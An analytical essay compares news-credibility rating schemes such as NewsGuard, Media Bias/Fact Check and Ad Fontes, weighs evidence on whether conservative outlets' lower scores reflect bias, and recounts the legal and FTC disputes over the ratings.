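NewsGuard agrees much better with the Lasser list than with GDI. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022) reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.84 between NewsGuard and the Lasser list on which of 1,677 sites are unreliable. One likely reason is that the Lasser list grew out of lists of problematic sites, many of them easy to judge, while GDI's Italian sample consisted of prominent national and local news outlets.

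Easy cases can hide a lot of disagreement. When no outlets are tied, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of outlets and d is the difference between an outlet's places on the two lists. Suppose two schemes rank 1,000 outlets identically except for ten pairs of famous partisan outlets. In each pair, the two outlets are 300 places apart and the schemes put them in opposite orders. The sum of d² is 20 × 300² = 1,800,000, so ρ is still 0.989. A user who only ever asks about those 20 outlets would find that the schemes contradict each other every time.

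Real ratings show a similar pattern. Lin and colleagues print scores for twelve example outlets, and the rank correlation between MBFC and the fact-checkers across them is 0.78. The correlation is only 0.15 among the six well-known partisan outlets, which are HuffPost, Common Dreams and Raw Story on the left and Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax on the right. MBFC gave Common Dreams 0.75 and Fox News 0.58, while the fact-checkers gave them 0.03 and 0.48. Six outlets are too few for a general estimate, but they are the kind of outlet over which people accuse raters of bias.

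### Fox News, MS NOW, The New York Times and Newsmax

MS NOW is the current name of MSNBC, the left-leaning US cable channel. Which of Fox News and MS NOW looks more credible depends on the scheme:

| Scheme | Fox News | MS NOW |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 0 to 100 | 69.5 | 20 points lower |
| MBFC factual mark, 0 (best) to 10 (worst) | 7.1, "Low" | 5.8, "Mixed" |
| Ad Fontes website reliability, 0 to 64 | 33.87 | 34.45 |
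| Lin and colleagues' combined score, 0 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The Washington Times (2025) reported that NewsGuard gave Fox News 69.5 out of 100, and the Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models* (June 2026) reported that MS NOW scored 20 points lower. NewsGuard awards either all or none of a criterion's points, so the gap can be partly traced to particular criteria. Every criterion is worth a multiple of 2.5 points except false content (22) and responsible reporting (18). Fox lost 30.5 points, which is possible only if it failed on responsible reporting, passed on false content and lost another 12.5 points elsewhere. If Fox still had 69.5 in June 2026, MS NOW had 49.5, which means it also failed on responsible reporting and passed on false content. The whole gap therefore comes from the other seven criteria, which cover matters such as corrections, headlines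 and disclosure.

NewsGuard (2022) had scored both sites below 60 because they carried so many clips and transcripts from their channels' opinion shows. Fox's score fell to 57 after it failed the corrections criterion. The score later rose by 12.5 points, which is the weight of that criterion, so Fox probably passed it again.

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) puts Fox and MSNBC in the opposite order because it relies heavily on failed fact checks and counts what opinion hosts say on television. It says Fox's news division is generally factual but rates Fox overall "Low" because of misinformation in its most prominent programmes. MBFC's *MSNBC* profile also praises the straight news reporting, and lists seven failed fact checks against the channel's programmes.

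Ad Fontes rates the Fox News and MS NOW websites as almost equally reliable. The 25 recent articles listed in Ad Fontes Media's *MS NOW (MSNBC) Website Bias and Reliability* score between 29.33 and 43, all above the problem level of 24, so the site's middling score seems to reflect opinion and analysis more than falsehoods. Scores depend more on which product Ad Fontes rates than on which company publishes it. *Fox News Website Bias and Reliability* gives the website 33.87, while *Fox News Rundown Bias and Reliability* gives a Fox podcast 40.18, a difference about eleven times the gap between the Fox and MS NOW websites.

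NewsGuard and Ad Fontes also rank the New York Times and the conservative Washington Examiner in opposite orders. NewsGuard (2024) said the Examiner outscored the Times, which had dropped from 100 to 87.5 that year for not separating news clearly enough from opinion. In older Ad Fontes scores published by The Daily Wire, itself one of the rated outlets, the Times was above 40 and the Examiner at 34.73. Ad Fontes normally scores opinion lower than news reporting. NewsGuard takes points off for opinion only if an outlet mixes it with news or hides its point of view, so an outlet that publishes a lot of clearly labelled opinion can score well with NewsGuard and only moderately with Ad Fontes.

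NewsGuard and the older Ad Fontes scores both place Newsmax, a conservative cable channel and website, below Fox, but the gap is much larger in NewsGuard. NewsGuard gives Newsmax 20, which is possible only if it failed on both false content and responsible reporting. According to the Free Beacon, NewsGuard's reasons include false or misleading claims about health, US politics and the attack on the US Capitol. That score is 49.5 points behind Fox, or about half of NewsGuard's scale. In the older Ad Fontes scores, Newsmax was 5.5 points behind Fox, or about 9% of the scale. A rank correlation doesn't reflect the size of the gap, but a filter with a cut-off could remove Newsmax under one scheme and keep it under the other.

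The schemes sometimes rank a conservative and a liberal outlet in the same order. NewsGuard says in its *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) that the conservative Daily Caller outscores the liberal Daily Kos. Lin and colleagues' combined score, which excludes NewsGuard's ratings, also puts the Daily Caller ahead, at 0.47 to 0.41. This agreement doesn't settle whether lower scores for conservative outlets in general show bias.

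### Does agreement show that the ratings are accurate?

The six sources rank outlets similarly despite using different criteria, so Lin and colleagues conclude that the differences between outlets' ratings "may be veridical", or real. That conclusion is reasonable if the raters worked separately and saw the same facts. It doesn't follow if they copied one another, just as ten copies of a news report are not ten pieces of evidence, or if they share an assumption that misleads them all. Averaging the ratings reduces the effect of one rater's bias but, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, not the effect of a bias that all the raters share.

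Some of the agreement comes from copying. Iffy is made from MBFC's ratings, and the Lasser list includes MBFC among its sources, so three of the six rating sets contain MBFC's judgements. Correlations among those three partly compare MBFC with itself. A looser link is that MBFC relies on fact checks by members of the International Fact-Checking Network, which the eight fact-checkers also came from. In its *Ad Fontes Media* profile, MBFC calls Ad Fontes and AllSides friends with the same mission. This shows that the raters know each other's work, but it doesn't show that they copy it.

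Shared mistakes would be good evidence of copying, because people who check separately rarely make the same unusual error. NewsGuard's report on the Free Beacon cited an article about the voter registration group Vot-ER as an example of false content. The Free Beacon produced web pages that supported its story, and NewsGuard removed the example but did not concede an error or change the score. If another scheme had marked the Free Beacon down for the same article and given the same reason, it would probably have taken the example from NewsGuard.

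In *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) argue that MBFC agrees with NewsGuard and Ad Fontes because all three reflect the dominant political ideas of their time. They note that MBFC's factual score penalises one-sidedness, which builds in the assumption that centrist reporting is more factual. They also found that none of the 372 papers in their sample that mention MBFC adequately describes its ratings as one person's opinions.

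These are good reasons not to treat MBFC's ratings as the truth, but they don't show that the ratings are wrong. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues do not compare the scores with how often outlets publish false claims. High agreement fits their theory no better than it fits the simpler explanation that the raters saw the same facts. They do point out that MBFC redesigned its scoring in 2025, so the agreement Lin and colleagues found involved an older, vaguer method.

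Raters from different backgrounds could help separate the explanations. *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020) found that ordinary people's credibility ratings differed with their education and politics, and that journalism experts used different criteria from science experts. Agreement among journalists is therefore weak evidence that other informed people would reach the same verdicts.

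Another option is a measure that depends less on raters. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) estimates an outlet's reliability from the links between news sites, though it still relies partly on human judgement because the method learns from outlets that already have reliability labels. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used this measure to check whether Google's AI summaries cite more credible sites than the first page of ordinary search results. The differences were tiny, and their direction depended on the measure. The AI summaries scored higher on Lin and colleagues' combined score, MBFC and the Lasser list, but these measures overlap because the combined score includes the other two. The ordinary results scored higher on the link-based measure.

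Outlets' error rates would be the most direct evidence of what the raters are detecting. Researchers could take random articles from many outlets, remove the outlets' names and have checkers with different politics verify the factual claims. If higher-scoring outlets made fewer errors, the ratings would reflect real differences in accuracy. If partisan outlets scored lower than centrist ones with the same error rate, the raters would probably share an assumption that partisan outlets are less credible.

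Even this test would miss falsehoods that nobody can check. NewsGuard gives the state-owned China Daily a score of 44.5 but passes it on the criterion for false content. Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, told the Free Beacon that China's control of information may make some false claims impossible to disprove. Any scheme that relies on public evidence has this problem, so comparing such schemes with each other would not reveal it.

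### Outlets that the schemes miss

Coverage is best for large outlets in North America and Western Europe. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) found that NewsGuard's ratings are concentrated there, and that several genuine news outlets from Kenya, Nigeria and India were among the most shared unrated sites in its Twitter data. NewsGuard operates in Italy, but even there, in 2022, it had not rated three of the 34 prominent outlets in GDI's study.

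Small outlets are hard to judge under any of the schemes. *MEDIAREF* (2026), which tested how well language models write background checks on news outlets, found that local newspapers often have no outside reviews or fact checks, even though they may be trustworthy on local matters. With no evidence for or against these outlets, the models wrote plausible but uninformative statements.

MBFC rates outlets in many countries and deducts one point from an outlet's credibility score if its country has limited press freedom, or two if the country has almost none. Two points are enough to move a small, accurate, centrist outlet from high credibility to medium. The deduction makes sense for state media but is unfair to an independent newsroom that publishes accurate work despite censorship.

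*Consensus Credibility Scores*, by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, combines many lists to cover 24,118 domains across more than 100 countries. It uses Wikipedia discussions in English, French and Swedish, among other sources, converts each verdict to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the results. This fills many gaps, but if a site appears on only one list, its "consensus" score is a single rater's opinion. Science Feedback suggests that future versions could give less weight to raters who are often far from the average. That would reduce the influence of careless raters, but also of a rater who noticed something the others had missed.

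An assistant should treat an unrated site's credibility as unknown. Iffy lists only unreliable sites, so Lin and colleagues gave every unlisted site a perfect Iffy score of 1. One of those sites was whatdoesitmean.com, which the fact-checkers scored 0. An assistant that trusted every unrated site would make the same mistake, and one that distrusted them all would reject many honest local newspapers.

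## Whether lower scores for conservative outlets show bias

Right-leaning US outlets score lower on average than left-leaning ones in NewsGuard's ratings, and probably in most other schemes too, since the large schemes rank outlets similarly. Most researchers who have studied the ratings think these outlets publish more falsehoods and follow fewer editorial practices, while critics think the raters' politics affect the scores. Republicans also distrust the sites at the very bottom of the scale, which is fairly good evidence that those sites belong there. The evidence is much weaker for the big conservative outlets people argue about, such as Fox News.

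### How large the gap is

The size of the gap depends on which outlets are counted. MRC Free Speech America, part of the conservative Media Research Center, averaged the NewsGuard scores of outlets that AllSides had rated for political lean. According to the Washington Examiner's *Media ‘watchdog’ grades with heavy left-wing bias*, outlets on the left averaged 91 out of 100 and outlets on the right 66.

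Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) analysed NewsGuard's whole database in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*. According to a summary of the paper, left-leaning sites scored an average of 60.6 and right-leaning sites 26.4. NewsGuard had labelled the lean of only a third of its sites, most of them American.

Both averages are much lower than MRC's, probably because the database includes many small partisan sites that AllSides doesn't rate. The mix of sites can create a gap even if NewsGuard treats comparable outlets identically. In an invented example, established outlets average 75 and small partisan sites average 15 on both the left and the right. If established outlets make up 75% of the left-leaning sites but only 20% of the right-leaning ones, the left averages 60 and the right 27, which is close to the real averages.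 The mix is less likely to explain all of MRC's 25-point gap, because AllSides concentrates on better-known outlets.

NewsGuard also gives low scores to left-leaning sites. *MurkySky* (2025), a study of news links on the social network Bluesky, found that the English-language sources shared there leaned mostly left, as did those that NewsGuard considers unreliable. Bluesky's users lean left, so the result doesn't show that NewsGuard is equally strict with both sides.

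### The case that the outlets are less reliable

Jula Lühring, of the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, attributes the gap to the many right-wing US sites that often neglect professional editing standards. She adds that small, very partisan sites often lack the editorial and transparency measures that NewsGuard looks for. NewsGuard says its criteria assess journalistic practices, not politics, and that outlets across the political spectrum score highly.

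This explanation combines two claims, that right-leaning outlets publish more falsehoods and that they disclose less about themselves. The falsehoods matter more to an assistant. NewsGuard's weights give a rough idea of how much disclosure could matter, since the four criteria on ownership, advertising, management and authors are worth 25 points together. Even if every right-leaning site failed all four and every left-leaning site passed them, that would explain only 25 points of the 34-point gap between the two averages. At least nine points must come from the criteria on false content, responsible reporting, corrections, opinion and headlines.

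### The case that the raters are biased

MRC presents the gap itself as evidence of bias. It also objects that USA Today, which it considers left-leaning, is rated highly even though one of the paper's reporters had fabricated sources. The Free Beacon objects that a model trained on NewsGuard's ratings would treat Chinese state propaganda as more reliable than many American outlets. The dispute has since moved into government agencies and the courts.

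One scandal is little evidence of how often a large newspaper is wrong, and conservative outlets could score lower on average for reasons other than bias. But raters could also unintentionally favour the left in several ways.

The choice of criteria could introduce bias. Requirements such as named authors, published corrections and a clear division between news and opinion suit large, established newsrooms. If conservatives more often built new, small outlets because they distrusted those newsrooms, the criteria would lower those outlets' scores whether or not their stories were accurate.

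Raters and fact-checkers also choose what to examine. Suppose two outlets each get 5% of their claims wrong and correct none of them. If fact-checkers examine 200 claims from the conservative outlet and 40 from the liberal one, they will find about ten false claims in the first and two in the second. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) does not adjust for the number of claims examined, so its formula would put the conservative outlet about 3.2 points behind on a ten-point scale (0.40 × 8), even though the two outlets are equally accurate.

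Finally, raters have to judge disputed claims. A site can publish significant false claims and still pass NewsGuard's test on false content if, "in NewsGuard's judgment", the claims don't seriously risk misleading a visitor. Two sites with the same number of false claims can therefore get different results on this criterion, which is worth 22 points. A rater who thinks false claims about vaccines are more dangerous than false claims about police shootings might fail a site that publishes the first kind and pass a site that publishes the second.

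*Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) found that ordinary users and experts often consider a site's political alignment when they judge its reliability, although NewsGuard's criteria leave alignment out. The paper defends this habit because political motives are one reason people create misinformation. But the habit also means that an outlet's politics may still influence a rater who follows apolitical criteria, especially when a decision is close.

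Conservative outlets' lower scores could come partly from real differences in credibility and partly from bias. Comparing average scores can't separate the two, so the useful studies change who judges the outlets or check how the raters work.

### A check of NewsGuard's database

The Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard: Study Finds No Bias Against Conservative News Outlets* (2025) reports the results of Lühring's study of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries. The study is the most direct examination of NewsGuard so far, but it tests how NewsGuard selects sites much better than how it scores them.

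To test whether NewsGuard's choice of sites was biased, the researchers looked by hand for sites it had missed in the US, the UK and Germany. They found almost none with substantial traffic, and the missing sites did not lean consistently left or right. This is good evidence that NewsGuard doesn't skip popular left-leaning sites to spare them a bad score.

It is weaker evidence about small sites, which NewsGuard's staff add to the ones the company finds through traffic data. Small sites have a large effect on the averages. According to the summary of *Best practices*, the database grew from 2,375 to 12,288 sources between 2019 and 2024, and the average score fell from 71.8 to 63.6. The average fell because NewsGuard added low-scoring sites, not because it marked down existing ones. If the staff searched harder for bad sites on the right than on the left, the partisan gap would grow even if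 they scored every site fairly.

The researchers compared average scores across countries, topics and political leans, and tracked them over time. NewsGuard's lean labels agreed 83% of the time with the researchers' own coding and with Media Bias/Fact Check, so mislabelled sites probably don't explain conservative outlets' lower scores. The scores had also been stable since 2022, but that doesn't rule out bias, because a rater can be consistently biased.

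Right-leaning sites also score lower outside the United States. In Germany and Austria, left-leaning sources scored nearly twice as high on average as right-leaning ones, although the average for all sources was 77 in both countries, compared with 57 in the US. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) found that the political right on Twitter linked to lower-scoring sources than the left did in all six countries for which it had NewsGuard scores: the US, the UK, Canada, Germany, France and Italy. American politics alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, though all these results depend on NewsGuard's criteria.

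The differences between countries are more informative. *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022) graded the links politicians tweeted by their NewsGuard scores, and found a large gap between the parties in the US and smaller ones in the UK and Germany. This is evidence against bias in the criteria, because if they penalised conservative views as such, British and German conservatives should have done about as badly as Republicans. However, NewsGuard uses different experts for different countries, so its American analysts could still be stricter with the right than its German ones.

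The study can't rule out bias because it accepts NewsGuard's verdicts on individual sites. Lühring says that right-leaning sites score lower on NewsGuard's criteria, but critics dispute both the criteria and how analysts apply them. The researchers did not re-check a sample of articles to see whether NewsGuard had judged them correctly. Their conference slides, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), say of the database that "it's not reproducible, and we can't validate it". Lühring concludes that an inherent bias "seems unlikely", which is more cautious than the announcement's headline. Her co-author Jana Lasser cites Lin and colleagues' finding that NewsGuard agrees with other raters, but the raters would also agree if they shared a bias.

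The study also found a problem with using NewsGuard's cut-off of 60. When the researchers used the 2024 ratings, the share of untrustworthy links from politicians of the AfD, a far-right German party, roughly doubled. Almost all of the increase came from one tabloid, Bild, whose score had fallen below 60. A single new rating could therefore change how an assistant that filters at 60 treats a large part of a country's conservative press. The researchers recommend using the full score instead of the cut-off.

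### Trust ratings from both parties

Professional raters may share political assumptions, so some researchers have asked ordinary Republicans and Democrats to rate news sources instead. In a 2019 paper, the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand surveyed 1,010 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 970 people through the survey company Lucid. Participants rated how much they trusted 60 news sites: 20 mainstream outlets, 20 "hyperpartisan" sites such as Breitbart on the right and Daily Kos on the left, and 20 that published fake news. Pennycook and Rand gave the two parties' ratings equal weight.

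MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* reports the ratings from one of the surveys, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column averages the two parties:

| Sites | Republicans | Democrats | Balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Fox News | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Hyperpartisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake news sites | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Republicans trusted MSNBC more than Breitbart, and Democrats trusted Fox News more than Daily Kos. When the parties were weighted equally, every mainstream outlet scored higher than every hyperpartisan and fake news site, with one exception in the first survey. These balanced ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers. Republicans also mostly agreed with the fact-checkers about fringe conservative sites. If the fact-checkers had marked those sites down because of their own liberal views,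 Republicans should have disagreed with them.

The results don't support low scores for every conservative outlet. On the balanced average, Fox News did slightly better than mainstream outlets in general. According to Nieman Lab, Pennycook and Rand acknowledged that the high correlation came largely from the very low scores that everyone gave to hyperpartisan and fake news sites. Laypeople and fact-checkers disagreed much more about mainstream outlets. The parties also disagree about them. In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey about 30 major news sources, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to trust many of them, including ABC, CBS and NBC.

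The best objection to the study is that people distrust names they don't recognise. An honest local newspaper would probably have got a low rating too, because few participants would have heard of it. Facebook had planned to count only the ratings of people who knew a site, but when Pennycook and Rand tried this, the ratings became much worse at identifying unreliable sites. Rand's explanation is that most people who know a fake news site like it. Unfamiliarity is therefore a useful warning sign, but many of the low ratings came from people who had never read the site. They may also have picked up its reputation from journalists, in which case their views aren't independent of the professionals'.

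Unfamiliarity should affect obscure sites on the left and the right equally, so it can't create a partisan gap on its own. But it could if the right has more obscure sites, as NewsGuard's database seems to show. Pennycook and Rand suggested showing people sample articles before asking for a rating, which would make the ratings depend more on what a site publishes.

### What Trump and Biden supporters shared

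*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study in Nature that used ratings by laypeople to compare what people shared. Mosleh and four colleagues, including Pennycook and Rand, started with 100,000 Twitter users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020. They randomly sampled 9,000 of them, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020, and recorded the links they had shared in the month before the election. Nine months later they checked which accounts Twitter had suspended.

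Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4. The median user of the Trump hashtag had also shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median user of the Biden hashtag, based on the politically balanced laypeople's ratings. The eight fact-checkers' ratings gave the same result. The researchers found similar patterns in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, covering 2016 to 2023 and 16 countries.

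Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* reports that the researchers repeated the analysis using only Republicans' ratings and still found that the Trump group shared far more links to low-quality sites. Liberal bias among the raters can't explain that result. The article also notes that the balanced panel gave relatively high ratings to the New York Post and the Daily Mail, both right-leaning tabloids, so the panel wasn't marking outlets down just for being conservative.

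Rand concludes that unequal suspensions don't show whether the company was biased, because even a neutral policy will more often punish a group that shares more misinformation. Similarly, a gap in news ratings doesn't show whether the ratings are biased unless one also knows how the outlets behaved.

The study adds less to Pennycook and Rand's result than it may seem to. It used the same 60 sites, eight fact-checkers and 970 laypeople, so any effect of familiarity on the ratings carries over. Researchers had also already sorted the sites into mainstream, hyperpartisan and fake. If right-wing sites made up a higher proportion of their bad sites than of a complete list, the Trump group would share more "low-quality" links partly for that reason. Republican ratings of the 60 sites can't correct for bad left-wing sites missing from the list.

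The timing may have increased the gap too. Reason points out that Trump supporters had an obvious motive in 2020 to share false claims about a stolen election, while after 2016 Democrats were probably more likely to share dubious explanations for Hillary Clinton's defeat. The other datasets make it unlikely that the gap was limited to 2020, but they don't show how large it is in a typical year. The researchers also acknowledged that people who post election hashtags aren't typical voters.

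### Notes that need support from both sides

Studies of shared links judge a post by the site it links to and ignore posts without links. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, looked at specific posts instead, using X's Community Notes. In this system the users of X decide which posts need a correction:

1. A user flags a post as possibly misleading and writes a note explaining why.
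2. Other users vote on whether the note is helpful.
3. An algorithm checks whether the support includes people who usually disagree with each other.
4. If it does, X marks the note "helpful" and shows it under the post.

A note that a thousand Democrats like will normally fail if almost every Republican rejects it, while a note with fewer votes can pass if they come from both sides. This makes it hard for one party to use the system against the other.

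Renault and colleagues examined 218,382 English-language notes written between January 2023 and June 2024. They estimated each poster's party from the accounts the person followed and, if that was unclear, used a language model to read the person's recent posts. About 60% of the proposed notes were on posts by Republicans, as were about 70% of the 19,569 notes that passed. Republicans' posts received 13,658 helpful notes and Democrats' posts received 5,911, a ratio of 2.3. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.1 when they used only one of their two methods based on whom people followed. The imbalance was greatest for health, where 82% of the notes that passed were on Republicans' posts, and smallest for the economy, at 64%.

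The researchers tested two other explanations. The first was that Republicans post more on X, but Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts from 2014 to 2024. The second was that Democrats write most of the notes. That could explain why Republicans' posts attracted 1.5 times as many proposed notes as Democrats' posts. But a note needs support from both sides to be rated helpful, which should then have reduced the imbalance. Instead, Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes.

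This growth is harder to interpret than the researchers suggest, because it depends on the quality of both the notes and the posts. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 passed. Perhaps his posts were mostly accurate, or his opponents wrote many poor notes. If conservatives propose weak notes more often than liberals do, the pass rate will be lower for Democrats' posts even if both parties' posts are equally accurate.

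Volunteers also choose which posts to check, as professional fact-checkers do. Voting can remove a bad note but can't add one that nobody wrote. If liberal users searched for errors more carefully than conservative users did, they would find more of them on the right, and honest conservatives might agree with every note. The sample of all English-language posts doesn't rule this out, because most posts make no political claim. A better comparison would check every post in a random sample of political posts from both parties.

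Even with these problems, Community Notes is strong evidence that the difference between the parties is not just an opinion held by professional fact-checkers. It is only indirect evidence about outlets, because a politician can post a falsehood without linking to any news site, and a conservative newspaper isn't responsible for what its readers post. A large audience for false claims on one side makes it more likely that some outlets serve it, which fits the low scores of fringe right-wing sites, but this doesn't help much in deciding whether Fox News should score 70 or 85.

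### A test that could settle it

The blind check of random articles described earlier would show how often each outlet is wrong. To find out whether raters treat the two sides differently, researchers would also collect pairs of articles about the same event, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, matching news with news and opinion with opinion. They would remove outlet and author names, links and other clues to the source. Equal numbers of raters from the left, centre and right would check the factual claims and record falsehoods and misleading omissions. A second group with the same political mix would score the same articles with the names visible.

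| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Right-leaning articles contain more errors even with the names hidden | At least part of the gap in published scores is real |
| Both sides do equally well with the names hidden, but the right does worse with the names visible | Reputation or politics affects the raters |
| Both sides do equally well in both groups | The gap in published scores comes from the criteria, the choice of articles or the rating company's own judgements |
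| Left-leaning and right-leaning raters find errors in different articles | The facts themselves are in dispute, and an average would hide this |

The size of the difference also matters. If right-leaning articles had slightly more errors but the published scores were 40 points apart, both explanations would be partly correct.

Matching the articles leaves out stories that only one side covers. If an outlet reports ordinary events accurately but also publishes false stories about vaccines, the pairs could leave out the false ones, so they can't replace the random sample.

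If 5% of articles on one side and 10% on the other contained a serious error, the test would need about 435 articles from each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing individual outlets would take hundreds of articles from each, far more than the 5 to 20 that several rating schemes require. Some raters would guess an outlet's politics from its wording. Researchers could ask raters to name the outlet, then check whether the results change when ratings from those who named it correctly are excluded.

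Parts of this already exist. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, laypeople each rated the accuracy of 20 articles from a set of 207, and professional fact-checkers rated all 207. The articles came from Facebook, which had deliberately included more that its software had flagged as likely false, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often an outlet is wrong. The laypeople also judged only each article's headline and opening sentences.

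Blind surveys with raters of mixed politics already exist. In AllSides' *Rating the Bias of CBS News, Newsweek, The Daily Wire, MS NOW* (2025), 420 participants placed MS NOW at −5.08, close to the left end of the scale. They rated bias, so the result doesn't measure accuracy. Participants in a similar survey could identify false claims, but they would need time to check them.

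## The fight over ratings in government and the courts

The argument over bias in news ratings has spread to lawsuits, congressional inquiries and a merger review. It has had its biggest effects so far in advertising, where by the second half of 2026 federal orders limited how the six largest US agency groups could use ratings of news accuracy. Those orders don't cover AI developers, but federal AI policy has begun to raise similar questions.

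### The Global Disinformation Index's ten riskiest sites

In December 2022 the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) named the ten US news sites it considered riskiest: the American Spectator, Newsmax, The Federalist, The American Conservative, One America News, The Blaze, The Daily Wire, RealClearPolitics, Reason and the New York Post. Most are conservative and none is on the left. GDI sold its ratings to advertising companies, so being on the list could cost an outlet advertising revenue.

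Critics called it a blacklist of the right, while GDI said its index did not assess partisanship. The formula could have produced this list even if no one intended to punish conservatives, because sites lost so many points for heated language and missing policy pages. For the same reason, the list is poor evidence that these ten sites published the most falsehoods.

The dispute reached the courts because the State Department's Global Engagement Center, an office set up to counter foreign propaganda, had funded both GDI and NewsGuard. The Daily Wire, the state of Texas and the publisher of The Federalist sued the department in December 2023. The Texas Attorney General's *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) asked the court to stop officials from funding, testing or promoting technology that targets Americans' speech or the American press. The plaintiffs argued that officials had exceeded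 their legal powers, and the government replied that the outlets had not shown that its actions caused their losses. The judge let the case go ahead in May 2024. The Global Engagement Center closed that December, after Congress did not renew it.

In 2023, the left-leaning site Consortium News made a related claim in a lawsuit against NewsGuard and the US government. It alleged that NewsGuard had acted for the government when it gave the site a low rating. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2025. In the passages that NewsGuard quotes, the judge found too little to suggest that the government controlled NewsGuard's decisions, treated the disputed statements as opinion, and found that the site had not plausibly alleged they were false.

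### Newsmax's complaint about its score

According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Newsmax has said since 2022, on air and online, that NewsGuard is biased against conservative media. Newsmax also lobbied for a congressional investigation. Several House committees opened inquiries after Republicans took control in 2023, and in September 2024 the Small Business Committee's staff published a report accusing NewsGuard of bias. NewsGuard says the Oversight Committee's inquiry did not proceed after the company presented evidence that its ratings were nonpartisan.

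NewsGuard's main reply is that Newsmax failed basic journalistic tests that other conservative outlets passed. Fox News, National Review and The Washington Times all score higher. NewsGuard suggests that Newsmax's real motive is commercial, since it competes with those outlets for advertisers.

The higher scores are good evidence that NewsGuard doesn't fail outlets simply for being conservative, though it could still be stricter with them in close cases. The suggestion about motive is weak evidence, because a company losing money to an unfair rating would complain too. NewsGuard also points out that within a few months one advocacy group accused it of bias against conservatives and another of bias towards them, but this doesn't show the ratings are fair, because one of the groups could be right.

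NewsGuard still rated Newsmax unreliable in June 2026. Newsmax had more success with the Federal Trade Commission.

### China Daily above Newsmax

That same month, Sibarium (2026), in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, reported in the Washington Free Beacon that NewsGuard rated China Daily, which the Chinese state owns, more than twice as reliable as Newsmax. NewsGuard's weights allow only one way of dividing each score between the two largest criteria and the rest:

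| Criteria | China Daily | Newsmax |
|---|---|---|
| False or egregiously misleading content (22 points) | 22 | 0 |
| Responsible reporting (18 points) | 0 | 0 |
| The other seven (60 points) | 22.5 | 20 |
| Total | 44.5 | 20 |

The test on false content accounts for 22 of the 24.5 points between the two scores. If China Daily had failed it too, the scores would have been 22.5 and 20, a difference hardly worth reporting.

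NewsGuard answers that Chinese censorship may make some false claims impossible to disprove. A pass for a Chinese state newspaper may therefore mean only that nobody could check its claims, whereas a pass for an outlet in an open society suggests that people looked for significant falsehoods and didn't find enough to fail the site.

An assistant that filters out every outlet scoring below 60 would drop both China Daily and Newsmax. But if a developer used the full score as a ranking weight, China Daily would rank above Newsmax even on Chinese labour camps, a subject on which a Chinese state outlet's report is almost no evidence. A developer who licenses the scores would need a separate rule for state outlets, like the one NewsGuard applies in its own chatbot.

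Sibarium also recalls that Steven Brill, NewsGuard's co-founder, suggested in 2020 that the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a "hoax", though the laptop was real. One bad guess is weak evidence about the ratings of more than 12,000 websites, but critics have some reason to bring it up because Brill is one of the two chief executives who review them.

### From a demand for records to a set of advertising orders

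The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition and consumer-protection law. Donald Trump made Andrew Ferguson its chairman in January 2025. Two months earlier, as a commissioner, Ferguson had written on X that NewsGuard and GDI "led collusive ad-boycotts", possibly in violation of antitrust law.

On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. It had 31 parts and covered the period since the company's founding in 2018. The FTC wanted every rating, the methods behind them, financial reports, customers' names and, according to NewsGuard, reporters' notes. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages. The company said its legal costs equaled nearly 30% of its revenue from "brand safety", the industry's term for helping advertisers avoid unsuitable sites.

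Omnicom, one of the world's largest advertising groups, needed the FTC's approval to buy a rival, Interpublic, for $13.5 billion. As a condition of the merger, the FTC's draft order of June 2025 would have barred the merged company from making agreements that steer clients' advertising according to a publisher's political or ideological viewpoint. Newsmax complained that the order would still let Omnicom use NewsGuard. NewsGuard also reads the order that way, saying that its ratings don't depend on viewpoint.

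The final order, in September, closed the gap by changing the definition of a "political or ideological" viewpoint to include "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" and adherence to journalistic standards. An opinion that an outlet often publishes false stories therefore counts as a political viewpoint, even if the rater reached it by checking the stories. NewsGuard says the only public comments in favour of such a change came from Newsmax and groups that Newsmax funds, but the FTC also lists GB News, a British broadcaster.

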